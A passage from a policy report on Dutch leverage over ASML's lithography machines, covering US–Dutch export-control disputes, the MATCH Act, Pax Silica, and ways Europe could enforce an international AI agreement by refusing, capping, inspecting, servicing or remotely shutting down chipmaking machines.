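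Stopping servicing as well would be far harsher. In the illustrative case where 3 percent of machines fail every month, production at the start of 2028 would be 27 GW a year instead of 49 GW. Three-quarters of the difference is about 16 GW. At $50 billion per gigawatt, companies would be unable to fill roughly $800 billion of American data centres a year with chips. This is an upper estimate, because shortages of memory and packaging would have prevented some of that construction anyway. Companies would also spend much of the money later or on something else rather than lose it.

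The United States would lose much more than the Netherlands in absolute terms, but the Netherlands could suffer more relative to its size. ASML's sales in 2025 were equal to nearly 3 percent of Dutch economic output, and it spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. Timing also favours Washington, because if light sources stopped arriving, ASML would run out of EUV machines to sell within months, while machines already delivered would keep chip production rising for about a year. Only a halt in ASML's servicing would hurt American companies as quickly.

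The United States also has more ways than Europe to widen the dispute. American companies run most of the cloud services that European firms and governments use, and Washington's temporary restriction on Anthropic's models showed that it can cut off an AI service at short notice. The Dutch air force flies American F-35 fighters, which need American parts and software. With Russia at war in Ukraine, few European governments would risk losing American protection over ASML's exports. Europe could respond with tariffs or limits on American technology companies, which earn a great deal there, but it has no comparable military support to withhold.

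The former American officials Dylan interviewed about the 2022–2024 talks found it hard to imagine the Dutch winning such an exchange. But they were judging the Netherlands alone, and the largest EU governments now openly support it. A threat from the whole EU would be more credible, especially if Washington had acted first and European voters were angry. So far, though, the Dutch have responded to the MATCH Act mostly by lobbying, and Gallego's stated doubts are about the bill's breadth, not about losing ASML's machines.

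Washington may be restrained most by the risk that using its power will weaken it in the long term. Some officials feared that the foreign direct product rule would lead allies to design American components out of their products. ASML could not easily do this, because it would have to make light sources outside San Diego and replace every chip made with American technology. But moving light source production alone might be enough to reduce Washington's control. American law would still cover the machines, but Washington could no longer stop their production by blocking exports from one factory.

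## What the Netherlands has gained from controlling ASML, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018 the United States has repeatedly asked the Netherlands to keep ASML's machines out of China, and the Dutch have agreed to most of these requests. In return they have won time for ASML to keep selling, some matching limits on American companies, and a chance to be heard in Washington. No published agreement guarantees them access to AI chips or models, or gives them a vote on American export rules.

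| Episode | Washington's request | What the Dutch gave | What they got | Cost to the Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, 2018–2019 | Stop a sale to China | Let the licence lapse | Nothing public | One order and a future market |
| Newer DUV immersion machines, 2022–2024 | Join the American controls | A licence rule, then refusals | About a year of further sales, and limits on American firms | Later sales of those machines to China |
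| Older immersion machines, 2023–2024 | Match a wider American rule | A wider Dutch rule | The licensing decision back in Dutch hands | A Chinese threat against ASML |
| Servicing in China, 2024–2026 | Stop much of it | No general ban so far | Servicing continues | The risk that Congress imposes a ban |
| Pax Silica, 2026 | Join an American-led group | A signature | Consultation | Little |

### The EUV licence that lapsed

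Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed ASML in 2018 to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves. At the time they could claim control over the machine only if American parts made up more than 25 percent of its value, and a Commerce Department audit found that they did not. The officials had to persuade the Dutch instead. They raised the matter when the prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House in July 2019, and soon afterwards the Dutch decided not to renew the licence. The Dutch have granted no EUV licences for China since 2019, according to the Washington think tank CSIS's analysis *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*.

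This was probably the strongest legal position the Dutch have ever had, because Washington had not yet written the rules that now cover ASML's machines. No concession in return has become public. The Dutch may have had their own security worries about the sale, in which case they had less reason to ask for anything. ASML lost an order worth about $150 million and access to a market it has never been able to enter.

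### The deal of January 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of 11 types of advanced chip equipment that had no foreign substitute. It then turned to the Netherlands and Japan. CSIS concludes that it wanted them to ban exports of their advanced lithography machines to China and to promise that their companies would not supply replacements for the equipment American companies could no longer sell there.

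The United States wanted a deal largely because of the promise about replacements. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but could be "back up and running" in a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Companies in both countries would also have had a good reason to develop such equipment, with their American competitors shut out of China. The United States would then have given up sales and created stronger rivals while barely slowing China.

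The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November 2022 that Washington could not simply impose its changes, "because the Americans need us too". She also preferred to bargain without the EU. The South China Morning Post reported that she told parliament the Dutch might end up giving away the DUV machines and be worse off if they put their interests in "an EU basket".

President Biden raised the subject of ASML's machines with Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded a deal with the Dutch. Some officials told CSIS that it was more of an "understanding", since details were still open. Neither government published it, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. Outsiders therefore can't rule out private concessions to the Dutch.

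### Sales to China after the deal

The Dutch government published its rule on the newer immersion machines in June 2023. When the rule took effect in September, the government gave ASML licences to keep shipping those machines to China until January 2024. According to reports cited by Dylan, 21 DUV machines reached China in October and 16 in November.

In November the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, about the sales. The scale of the sales had surprised the Dutch government too, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink personally. In January 2024 the Dutch revoked licences for two of the most advanced immersion models.

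By then the United States had also claimed control over older immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government put those machines on its own export control list, a restriction it had tried to avoid. The United States then gave up its claim, which returned the decision over these exports to the Dutch government.

China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. Its share of DUV immersion machine sales rose from 26 to 45 percent over the same period, then to 70 percent in 2024. Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* puts China's share of total revenue at 33 percent for 2025. Quell reports that ASML expects about 20 percent for 2026.

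Chinese chipmakers seem to have bought early because they expected tighter rules, and CSIS says they were already doing this before October 2022. China's share of ASML's sales is expected to fall in 2026, but not necessarily because of export controls. Demand from AI companies has pushed ASML's total sales to a record, which shrinks China's share even if Chinese orders hold up. ASML's loss from the controls is therefore mainly sales of EUV machines and the best immersion machines that it might otherwise have made. That loss doesn't appear as a drop in the accounts, and the delay before each new rule gave ASML time to sell a great deal.

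### What the negotiators said about Dutch leverage

Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied whether control of ASML gave the Dutch leverage in the talks of 2022 to 2024. Dylan spent a few weeks on research and interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials involved in the talks, and grouped their answers under three questions: whether the Dutch would have acted on the same timeline without American pressure, what gave the Dutch influence, and why Washington did not use the foreign direct product rule sooner. That rule could have stopped ASML's sales without Dutch consent.

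The interviews support the view that the Dutch would not have acted without pressure. One former American official said they acted "because the United States was forcing them to". But the Dutch government told parliament in late 2024 that the Netherlands makes its own decisions on export control, according to answers published by the Tweede Kamer. It was responding to a question about how it would keep ASML from becoming a pawn in America's economic contest with China. The two accounts can both be true in a narrow sense, since a Dutch minister signed each rule, even if under pressure.

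#### Evidence that the Dutch had leverage

The best evidence of Dutch gains is that Washington restricted its own companies first. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said publicly that allies had wanted the United States to have "skin in the game", and called the October 2022 rules a "down payment". The equipment maker Lam Research suffered most. The rules also addressed an old Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition equipment was helping Chinese factories manage without EUV machines. One former official described the rules as a bet on getting Dutch agreement quickly.

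The slow introduction of the Dutch rule and the licences of September 2023 support the same conclusion. Dylan adds that even the American claim over older machines helped the Dutch somewhat, because they could tell Beijing that Washington was coercing them.

The interviewees attributed Dutch influence only partly to ASML. They also credited a small group of technically strong officials, close cooperation between the government and the company (they sometimes joined calls together), and the personal attention of Rutte and his national security adviser.

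#### Evidence that they did not

Dylan finds the case against leverage stronger. The October 2022 rules were not simply a gift to the Dutch, because Washington would not have adopted them unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chip production. The two governments had agreed the whole timetable in January 2023, so the months of waiting were planned. The licences for further shipments lasted only until Washington found out about them.

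Many of the former American officials regretted being so patient. One called the foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use. They said they held back mainly because the Biden administration had promised to repair alliances and believed that voluntary cooperation was worth more than forced cooperation, and none cited the risk of Dutch retaliation.

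Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Agreeing a timetable in advance may itself have been a gain for the Dutch negotiators. And since the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American customers, the officials may have been unafraid because such a threat would have been harmless, or because they didn't expect one. One interviewee leaned towards the second explanation, saying that using ASML as a weapon would require the Dutch to accept more risk than they had been willing to.

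The sample is also probably small, since the study took only a few weeks, and it covers a single dispute with an administration that was unusually committed to alliances. Former officials may prefer to remember their restraint as a matter of principle. Although the study is good evidence of how the two sides behaved when the Dutch made no threat, it is weak evidence of what would happen if they made one.

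#### The three conditions

Dylan's three conditions for leverage come from this case. The first is that the larger power has no easy substitute. The Netherlands meets it for EUV machines and very nearly for DUV immersion machines, where Nikon is the only competitor. The second is that the larger power loses more from a cut-off than the smaller one. Dylan doubts that the Netherlands meets this condition, because the Dutch could hurt the United States only by sacrificing ASML's business, which would be "mutually assured destruction at best". The third is that the smaller power can withstand retaliation for long enough to matter. The Dutch are weakest here, because Washington could respond through finance or security as well as chips.

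All three are about cutting off the leading power itself. In 2022 the Dutch had a different kind of leverage, which was that they could keep selling to China. Its strength depended mainly on whether Washington could have stopped the sales alone. Washington lacked the rules to do so in 2019, but it had them by 2023 and held back only because it preferred cooperation. The Dutch position therefore depended heavily on American attitudes to allies, which can change with an election.

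### The dispute over servicing

The US and Dutch governments still disagree about whether ASML may sell and service less advanced machines in China. In autumn 2024 members of parliament were already asking whether the Dutch government planned to stop renewing licences for spare parts for machines in China, according to written answers by the trade minister, Klever (2024). ASML still services machines in China, and the MATCH Act would end most of that work.

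Servicing and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of ASML's sales, according to Ma (2026) in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Halting maintenance in China could also stall a large part of the world's chip production, Gore-Langton (2026) warns in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*.

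The Dutch also object on principle. In written answers to parliament in June 2026, the trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), said that Dutch and European export controls are neutral between countries and that officials judge each application on its merits. The American bill calls for controls on China as a whole, with refusal as the default. If the Dutch agreed, they would give up the argument that has let them restrict exports to China without officially singling it out.

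So far the Dutch have relied mostly on persuasion. Three ministers, including the prime minister, raised their objections while the king and queen were visiting the United States. Gore-Langton writes that the cabinet also hopes that presenting the Netherlands as a reliable partner will persuade Congress that the existing restrictions are enough. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reports that the prime minister said on 4 December that the cabinet would write to Congress, as parliament already had.

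The Dutch government's tone has hardened, though. In June Sjoerdsma refused to speculate about using any European legal instrument against the bill. By late November, according to a Reuters report that Ma cites, the minister told parliament that if the bill passed, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the EU to limit the damage, including through possible countermeasures. The minister also complained that Washington applies a double standard by letting some advanced AI chips go to China while demanding tighter controls from allies.

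This is the closest the Dutch have come to a threat. They have not said what the countermeasures would be, and nothing suggests that they would include ASML's machines. But it is a clear change from 2022, when Schreinemacher saw bargaining through the EU as a danger. The Dutch now want the EU's backing, perhaps because they no longer expect an American administration to hold back for the sake of the alliance.

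### Nexperia and the cost of Chinese retaliation

Restricting exports to China has so far cost the Dutch less than many feared. In September 2024 the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported that Beijing was threatening to shut ASML out of the Chinese market. When members of parliament asked what that would mean, the cabinet declined to speculate (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The Dutch extended their export rule to the older immersion machines within days, and China kept buying. Its chipmakers had no good alternative to ASML, so carrying out the threat would have hurt them first.

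China can retaliate, however, by restricting other goods. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their first DUV rule, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The controls applied to all countries, so the Dutch rule was at most one of the reasons for them.

China's block on exports by the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in autumn 2025 is a much clearer case of retaliation. At the end of September, the Dutch government had taken power over the company's major decisions under a 1952 law meant to secure supplies in an emergency. China blocked the exports within days, carmakers around the world faced shortages within weeks, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November. Chen's *Netherlands looks to move past Nexperia dispute with China, Dutch minister says* reports that the two governments were still working on a settlement in July 2026,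 though the Dutch trade minister said they were cooperating "extremely well".

The chips China blocked are simple, and many cost only a few cents. ASML's machines are far harder to replace, but halting their delivery would take about a year to reduce the supply of finished chips. China's block worked sooner because carmakers hold small stocks and need time to approve a substitute part. In a dispute that lasts a few weeks, withholding a cheap component can therefore exert more pressure than withholding an EUV machine.

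The Nexperia dispute differs from an embargo on lithography machines because China was reacting to the seizure of control over a Chinese-owned company, which it may have found more provocative than an export rule. China already has to do without EUV machines, so a continued ban on them would give it little new reason to retaliate. A ban on servicing its DUV machines would provoke it much more, and the Nexperia dispute suggests that the first companies hurt could be European carmakers with no connection to ASML.

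### Pax Silica

On 23 June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of states that coordinates the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration at its launch in December 2025. The Dutch attended the launch but waited to join until they could do so with their European partners. The European Commission signed for the EU in the same week as the Netherlands (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

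Membership brought no binding rights. The declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), consists of shared beliefs and intentions. It sets up no votes or dispute procedure, and it does not oblige members to consult one another before changing their export rules. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, calls it "a non-binding declaration of intent" that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

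The declaration's signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of technologies shaping the AI economy. Elsewhere, the declaration lists frontier models and computing power among the areas for cooperation. The commitment on access comes close to what Europe might want from an AI agreement, but the signatories promise only to try, so a partner would have nothing to enforce if access stopped.

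The US government evidently did not regard joining Pax Silica as a guarantee of access to American AI models. When the Netherlands signed, US restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models were still in force. Reporters asked the State Department about them at a Pax Silica event two days later. A representative replied that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition was built on that understanding, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

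The Dutch government instead expects economic benefits, namely more financing for AI, more high-tech jobs and a stronger trading position (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). These may come, but the declaration assigns no money or contracts to the Netherlands.

Membership didn't settle the argument over ASML either. Sterling and Alper report in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* that the trade minister signed during a trip made mainly to lobby against the MATCH Act, and warned in Washington against "cooperation by force". They call Dutch participation "an important win" for American technology diplomacy. Five months later, the bill's supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. If the Dutch hoped signing would soften Congress, it had not done so by then.

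On the other hand, the Dutch gave up very little. The declaration binds the Netherlands no more than it binds the United States, and it leaves Dutch licensing powers untouched. Regular meetings may also help the Dutch government learn early what Washington is planning, but that falls well short of holder-like status, in which a state would have a vote or guaranteed access.

### What American persistence says about the value of Dutch consent

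A more hopeful reading of this record is that the United States needs Dutch cooperation. American officials have sought it for about seven years, from the White House meeting of 2019 to Pax Silica, and they probably would not have done so if they could get everything they wanted by decree. CSIS's account supports this reading, describing the October 2022 controls as a gamble that could have "backfired disastrously" without the Netherlands and Japan. Even the MATCH Act would give allies several months to adopt the controls themselves before the United States imposed its own.

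Dutch consent has some value to Washington because it brings the help of officials who know ASML well, avoids a quarrel with an ally, and reduces the incentive for European companies to remove American parts from their products. But Washington has no reason to offer more for that consent than it would lose by acting alone. In 2019 that loss was large because Washington had no ready legal means of stopping the EUV sale. The rules it has written since then have reduced that loss, and the MATCH Act would make acting alone close to automatic.

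The Dutch may also have received little because they asked for little. In public, at least, they have sought only looser or later rules, or the same rules for American companies. They are not known to have asked for computing power, access to models or a say in AI policy in return for restricting ASML. The record therefore doesn't show whether Washington would refuse such a request, though the best time to make one was probably 2019.

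## How Europe could enforce an AI agreement through lithography

Europe could enforce an AI agreement by refusing ASML's machines to some countries, capping deliveries, requiring inspections, withdrawing service or shutting machines down remotely. The United States could impose most of these measures on any other country by itself, so an agreement would need Europe's consent mainly if it also restrained American companies.

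### The draft agreement's rules for chips and machines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with today's methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025 it published a full draft treaty with commentary, by Scher and colleagues, that limits AI training runs by the number of operations they use. Developers could carry out runs below 10²² operations without approval. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The parties would ban runs above 10²⁴, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. That ceiling is about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that DeepSeek used to train V3, a model near the frontier in August 2025.

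Inspectors can enforce such limits only if they know where the chips are. Each party would have 120 days to declare every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and open it to monitoring. Four Rubin processors would exceed that threshold.

The article on chip production is the one that would affect ASML most. Its main rules are:

- Factories that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.
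- Parties can normally sell AI chips to one another.
- A party can sell equipment for making AI chips to another party only if every member of the agreement's Executive Council consents. The council weighs the risk that the buyer will divert the machine or leave the agreement.
- Parties normally refuse both chips and equipment to everyone else.
- The council can cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year.

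Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking machines more strictly than chips because a chip is useful for a few years, while a machine can make chips for many. They worry especially about a country that joins the agreement, builds up a chip industry and then leaves. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or destroy its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

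The United States and China would be the council's only initial members, so each could veto any EUV machine that ASML wanted to sell to another party. Today, SK Hynix in South Korea can get a machine if the Dutch government agrees and American law does not forbid it. Under the draft, Beijing would have to agree too. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without such an arrangement, the rule against sales to outsiders would cover TSMC, ASML's largest customer.

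The draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips. ASML would probably have to stop its work on stronger light sources or carry it out under supervision. The same would apply to China's EUV project and to the American start-ups that hope to replace parts of ASML's machines. Such an agreement might therefore prolong ASML's monopoly while freezing its technology.

Equipment controls are meant to stop anyone from building a chip factory that inspectors don't know about. They could not enforce the training ceiling by themselves, because on the earlier assumptions a 100-day run of 10²⁴ operations needs only 58 Rubin processors, and one EUV machine can do the exposures for them in about three and a half hours.

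States that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to lithography machines and, under measures described in a post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, face import bans on their AI services. The team also predicts that these states' existing chips will wear out or become obsolete. States that joined could use the members' data centres for approved purposes. If an outsider kept pursuing superintelligence, the draft agreement would let parties escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to military strikes on AI hardware. Refusing lithography machines is among the mildest of these measures, but it has to start years before the others to have much effect.

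### Five measures, from refusal to remote shutdown

#### Refusing machines to outsiders

Refusing export licences for lithography machines prevents a country without an advanced chip factory from building one. The refusal takes effect with the first rejected application, but the country loses nothing it already has. The pressure builds over years, as its chips age and other countries' chips improve. The Dutch government also learns from licence applications who is trying to buy the machines.

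A country that can't get lithography machines may still get compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A country outside the agreement could also rent chips in a member country, which the draft allows under monitoring. Once China can export its own lithography machines, ASML's refusal to sell will achieve little unless China has joined the agreement.

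#### Capping deliveries

A cap would slow the growth of chip production everywhere, including in countries that keep to the agreement. The slowdown would begin about a year after the cap took effect.

Upgrades to existing machines are the main loophole in a cap on new ones. If the parties allowed 30 new EUV machines a year and chipmakers also upgraded 100 machines of the previous model, the upgrades would add as much capacity as 37 more machines of that model. Capacity could then grow by about twice the permitted amount. A workable cap would have to count wafers per hour instead of machines.

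At around $250 million per machine, delivering 30 a year instead of 65 would cost ASML nearly $9 billion annually, though it could charge more for each one because so many buyers are waiting. The parties would also have to agree on who gets the machines.

#### Supplying only factories that accept inspection

Under this rule, a factory that wants a new machine first has to let inspectors in. Of the five measures, only this one is designed mainly to detect cheating. Inspectors could compare the machine's records with the factory's declared output. Suppose a machine makes 591,000 exposures in a year and the declared chips account for only 500,000. The unexplained 91,000 would be enough to make about 23,000 AI processors and their memory.

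The comparison has a margin of error, because factories also expose test wafers and wafers that they later scrap. If inspectors had to accept a 5 percent gap as normal, a factory could hide the exposures for about 7,400 processors a year on each machine, more than the 5,800 needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would therefore also have to track the finished chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible, because today's AI chips can be recognised by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

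PauseAI (2025), which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, has asked the Dutch government and ASML for a version of this rule, and about 25 people protested in support of it in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025. ASML would supply only customers that commit to a moratorium on superintelligence through binding agreements, submit to checks by an independent commission, and require the same of their own business customers. The last condition matters most because ASML's buyers don't train frontier models. ASML would have to bind TSMC, which would have to bind Nvidia, which would have to bind the companies that do the training.

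No such moratorium exists yet, so the demand would require a few companies to create one by contract. Every leading chipmaker depends on ASML, so the rule would at least treat them alike. But a chipmaker could refuse and keep using the machines it has, and for some years it might earn more that way than by turning away AI customers. The Dutch government could write the conditions into export licences for Taiwan and South Korea, but not for the United States, because exporting new EUV machines there requires no individual licence.

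#### Withholding service

Withdrawing service reduces the output of a factory's existing machines, probably within weeks or months. ASML could withhold upgrades first, then spare parts and engineers. If the factory complied, ASML could repair much of the damage, so the measure is better suited to bargaining than destroying equipment.

Factories can prepare for a threat they see coming by stocking spare parts. An agreement could make this harder by licensing only as many parts as a factory normally uses.

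Europe would also lose information by imposing an embargo. ASML's engineers and data links show whether a machine is still in place and how it is running. A government under embargo would probably expel the engineers and cut the links, just when other countries most wanted to know what the factory was doing.

#### Shutting machines down remotely

According to PauseAI, ASML has installed remote shutdown capabilities in its machines. ASML has not published how a shutdown would work, but there are two obvious designs.

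In the first design, ASML sends the machine a command to stop. It could stop within minutes, but a factory that expected the command could disconnect the machine beforehand. In the second, the machine keeps running only if it regularly receives a new permission, so disconnecting it wouldn't keep it running. Scher and colleagues describe a similar lock for AI chips, which would need approval from several countries to keep working. The second design would be harder to evade but more dangerous, because a fault in the permission system, or an attacker who got into it, could stop most of the world's production of advanced chips.

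Even a complete shutdown of lithography machines would not interrupt AI training under way, because the chips are already in data centres. Wafers that had been through their last exposure would also still become chips.

The Dutch government appears to have no clear power to order a shutdown. Export law lets it stop shipments but not disable machines that customers already own. The emergency law it used against Nexperia is meant to secure supplies, which is nearly the opposite of shutting machines down. ASML would also have to expect every other customer to look for a machine that can't be shut down this way. The least controversial case is probably a factory that an invader has seized, since its owner might also want the machines shut down.

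### Whether ASML can account for every machine

The American allegation that an EUV machine had reached China shows how well outsiders can check where the machines are. After Howard Lutnick raised the allegation at a meeting in April 2026, ASML circulated a document in Washington denying it, according to Hawkins and Leonard's *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*. In the document, ASML says that 314 EUV machines are in operation and 26 have been decommissioned, with none in China. ASML also says that it automatically detects any interruption, odd behaviour or loss of connection, and that customers can't move a machine without its help.

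If those claims are accurate, diverting a working machine would be very difficult:

1. The thieves would have to disconnect the machine, which would alert ASML at once.
2. They would have to take it apart without ASML's engineers and ship it out unnoticed. Malay Mail (2026) gives the weight of ASML's most advanced machines as 180 tons.
3. They would have to reassemble and adjust it in China, which takes many months even with ASML's help.
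4. They would then have to keep it running without ASML's parts and service.

No outsider has publicly confirmed ASML's account, and the company has a lot to lose if Washington doesn't believe it. But senior American officials declined to say whether they had seen evidence of a complete EUV machine in China. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence pointed out that making advanced chips with such a machine would probably also require restricted tools from other foreign companies. On the public evidence, China is unlikely to have a working EUV machine.

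The officials made a narrower claim to Hawkins and Leonard, that they had evidence ASML had shipped China components that *could* be used in EUV machines, and special equipment for transporting the machines. They refused to show the evidence, citing the sensitivity of their sources. ASML replied that it had never shipped China any component or equipment "specially designed" for an EUV machine. Both statements about components could be true, because a general-purpose part can fit an EUV machine without being designed for one.

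Remote monitoring provides little information about parts. The Shenzhen project has already used parts from older ASML machines, and a team trying to copy an EUV machine can learn a lot from a broken mirror or laser. The 26 decommissioned machines may therefore be a greater risk than the 314 in use. Scher and colleagues would treat a broken AI chip as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. An agreement could apply the same rule to the main parts of EUV machines.

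A state that distrusts ASML would also want someone else to count the machines. An international agency could receive the same signals as ASML and send inspectors to the machines. Visiting all 314 EUV machines would be manageable because only a handful of chipmakers own them, whereas smugglers may have moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips without anyone knowing exactly how many. DUV machines would be harder to track because China alone has more than 300 from ASML, there is a second-hand market, and ASML's document makes claims only about EUV.

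The draft agreement would not necessarily have settled the dispute. The United States could have raised its concern, and China would have had five days to explain. The United States could then have asked for an inspection of the suspected site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have had to approve the inspection by consensus, so China, as a council member, could have blocked it. The United States would then have had to rely on its own intelligence, much as it did in 2026. Under the present rules, any investigation of ASML falls to Dutch customs, and in June the Dutch trade minister said the government had taken no action over the allegation.

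### Which agreements need European consent

The table shows what Washington could do alone in other countries and what Europe would need in order to do the same to factories in the United States.

| Measure | Could Washington impose it alone on other countries? | What would Europe need to impose it on American factories? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing machines | Yes, under its export rules | The Commission ends the general licence for these exports, and the Dutch refuse |
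| Capping deliveries | Yes, by rationing light sources from San Diego | The same |
| Requiring inspections | Yes, as a condition of American licences | The same, with conditions on Dutch licences |
| Withholding service | In part now, and more fully under the MATCH Act | A wider EU law on technical assistance, and limits on exports of parts |
| Shutting machines down | Only with ASML's help | Probably a new law, and ASML's help |

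#### The United States and China against third states

An agreement like MIRI's would need little from Europe to keep lithography machines from countries outside it. The United States can block ASML's sales, and China can stop its manufacturers from selling a substitute. The MIRI Technical Governance Team names the Netherlands and Taiwan among the key countries because of their place in the supply chain. Dutch participation would make the controls easier to run, but the Dutch could expect to gain little by threatening to stay out, because they would lose access to AI chips and American law would still apply to ASML.

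Europe would matter more if the United States or China broke the agreement. China could not trust the US government to stop ASML's deliveries to American factories after an American breach. The Dutch government and the European Commission could stop them, and could also cut off China's DUV machines after a Chinese breach, so each side might value Europe as a third party able to punish the other.

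A serious weakness of that role is that Europe could not prevent a quick breach. A power that already has large data centres could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days, long before a halt in deliveries affected its supply of chips. Europe could still punish a breach that involved years of building new chip factories.

#### An American-led group against China

China would not have to sign an agreement in which other countries deny it the means to build frontier AI. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, proposes a version of such an agreement. It would control exports of lithography machines based on what the machines can do, regardless of what buyers declare, and would presume that export licences for all of China should be denied. It would also restrict ASML's servicing of immersion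 DUV machines already in China.

The United States could secure the ban on new machines without European consent, and the MATCH Act would extend its control to servicing. Ghori argues instead that Washington doesn't control the most important source of leverage in its contest with China. That was a fair description in 2019, but it is hard to reconcile with the rules Washington has written since.

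The United States has often been unwilling to use its power, though. Hawkins and Leonard cite SwaySure, a Chinese partner of Huawei that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2024. The United States could force ASML to stop working with SwaySure, but had not done so by June 2026, even though its officials complained about the relationship. The Trump administration first threatened to cut ASML off from China completely, then asked only for narrower measures, mainly on maintenance. By June, those talks had produced no substantive result. American citizens and companies are barred from repairing certain restricted machines in China, but Dutch and Japanese engineers are still allowed to.

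European consent would therefore make an embargo on China more thorough and less burdensome for Washington, although Washington could manage without it. That consent may also be slow to get. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that the Netherlands and Japan can't simply agree to join a small group controlling DUV machines, because both would first need demanding legislation. For the Netherlands, this applies more to servicing than to the machines, since the minister has already added immersion machines to the national list without a new act of parliament.

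#### Middle powers against both

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* finds that middle powers acting alone mostly cannot make a superpower stop. They can ally with one and hope it wins the race and respects their independence, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The follow-up, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes that they instead form a coalition without waiting for the United States or China.

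The coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. It would publish limits on AI research and the penalty for each breach. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. All members would impose each penalty together so that no single country faced all the retaliation.

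The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both world economic output and world population. The EU has about 18 percent of output at market exchange rates but less than 6 percent of the population. Together, the EU and India would pass both thresholds.

In this case European consent is essential, because Washington would be one of the targets. The coalition would have to refuse machines to American factories and to the Taiwanese and South Korean factories that supply American AI companies. If Taiwan and South Korea joined, the coalition would hardly need ASML, because they could withhold finished chips and memory, which would hurt those companies much sooner. But both rely on American protection, so they are among the least likely members. Other potential members may not trust Europe with the machines, as the proposal for a rival EUV machine in ORF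 Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck* suggests.

A coalition that wants less AI development would be harder to deter by threatening to cut off ASML's light sources from San Diego. If Washington did so, ASML could not finish new EUV machines for anyone, and the coalition would get the worldwide halt in deliveries it wanted. The Netherlands would still suffer a heavy economic loss, and Washington could retaliate in other ways, such as by withdrawing military support. Coalition members could share the burden of trade sanctions, but India could not replace American forces in Europe.

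The coalition would also have to act early. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* accepts that even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach, because it would tolerate enormous temporary losses. An embargo on lithography machines would need to start at least a year before a superpower came to believe this in order to affect the supply of chips in time.

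## What suppliers of uranium and enrichment gained in the nuclear order

The Dutch have so far used their control of ASML mostly to gain time and consultation. Some suppliers in the nuclear order gained more. In three cases, states without nuclear weapons held something the nuclear powers needed.

| Case | Asset | Promise | Means of enforcing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, from 1944 | Uranium from the Congo | A share in civilian nuclear energy | Almost none, apart from a tax on the ore | More revenue from 1951, reactor technology from 1955, no say over weapons |
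| Uranium producers in the International Atomic Energy Agency, from 1957 | Ore and nuclear technology | Seats on the governing board | A statute that is hard to amend | A vote without a veto |
| The Netherlands in Urenco, from 1970 | Centrifuges for enriching uranium | An equal share and a supply of fuel | A veto, arbitration and a plant on Dutch soil | Lasting joint control, under inspection |

### Belgium and the uranium of the Congo

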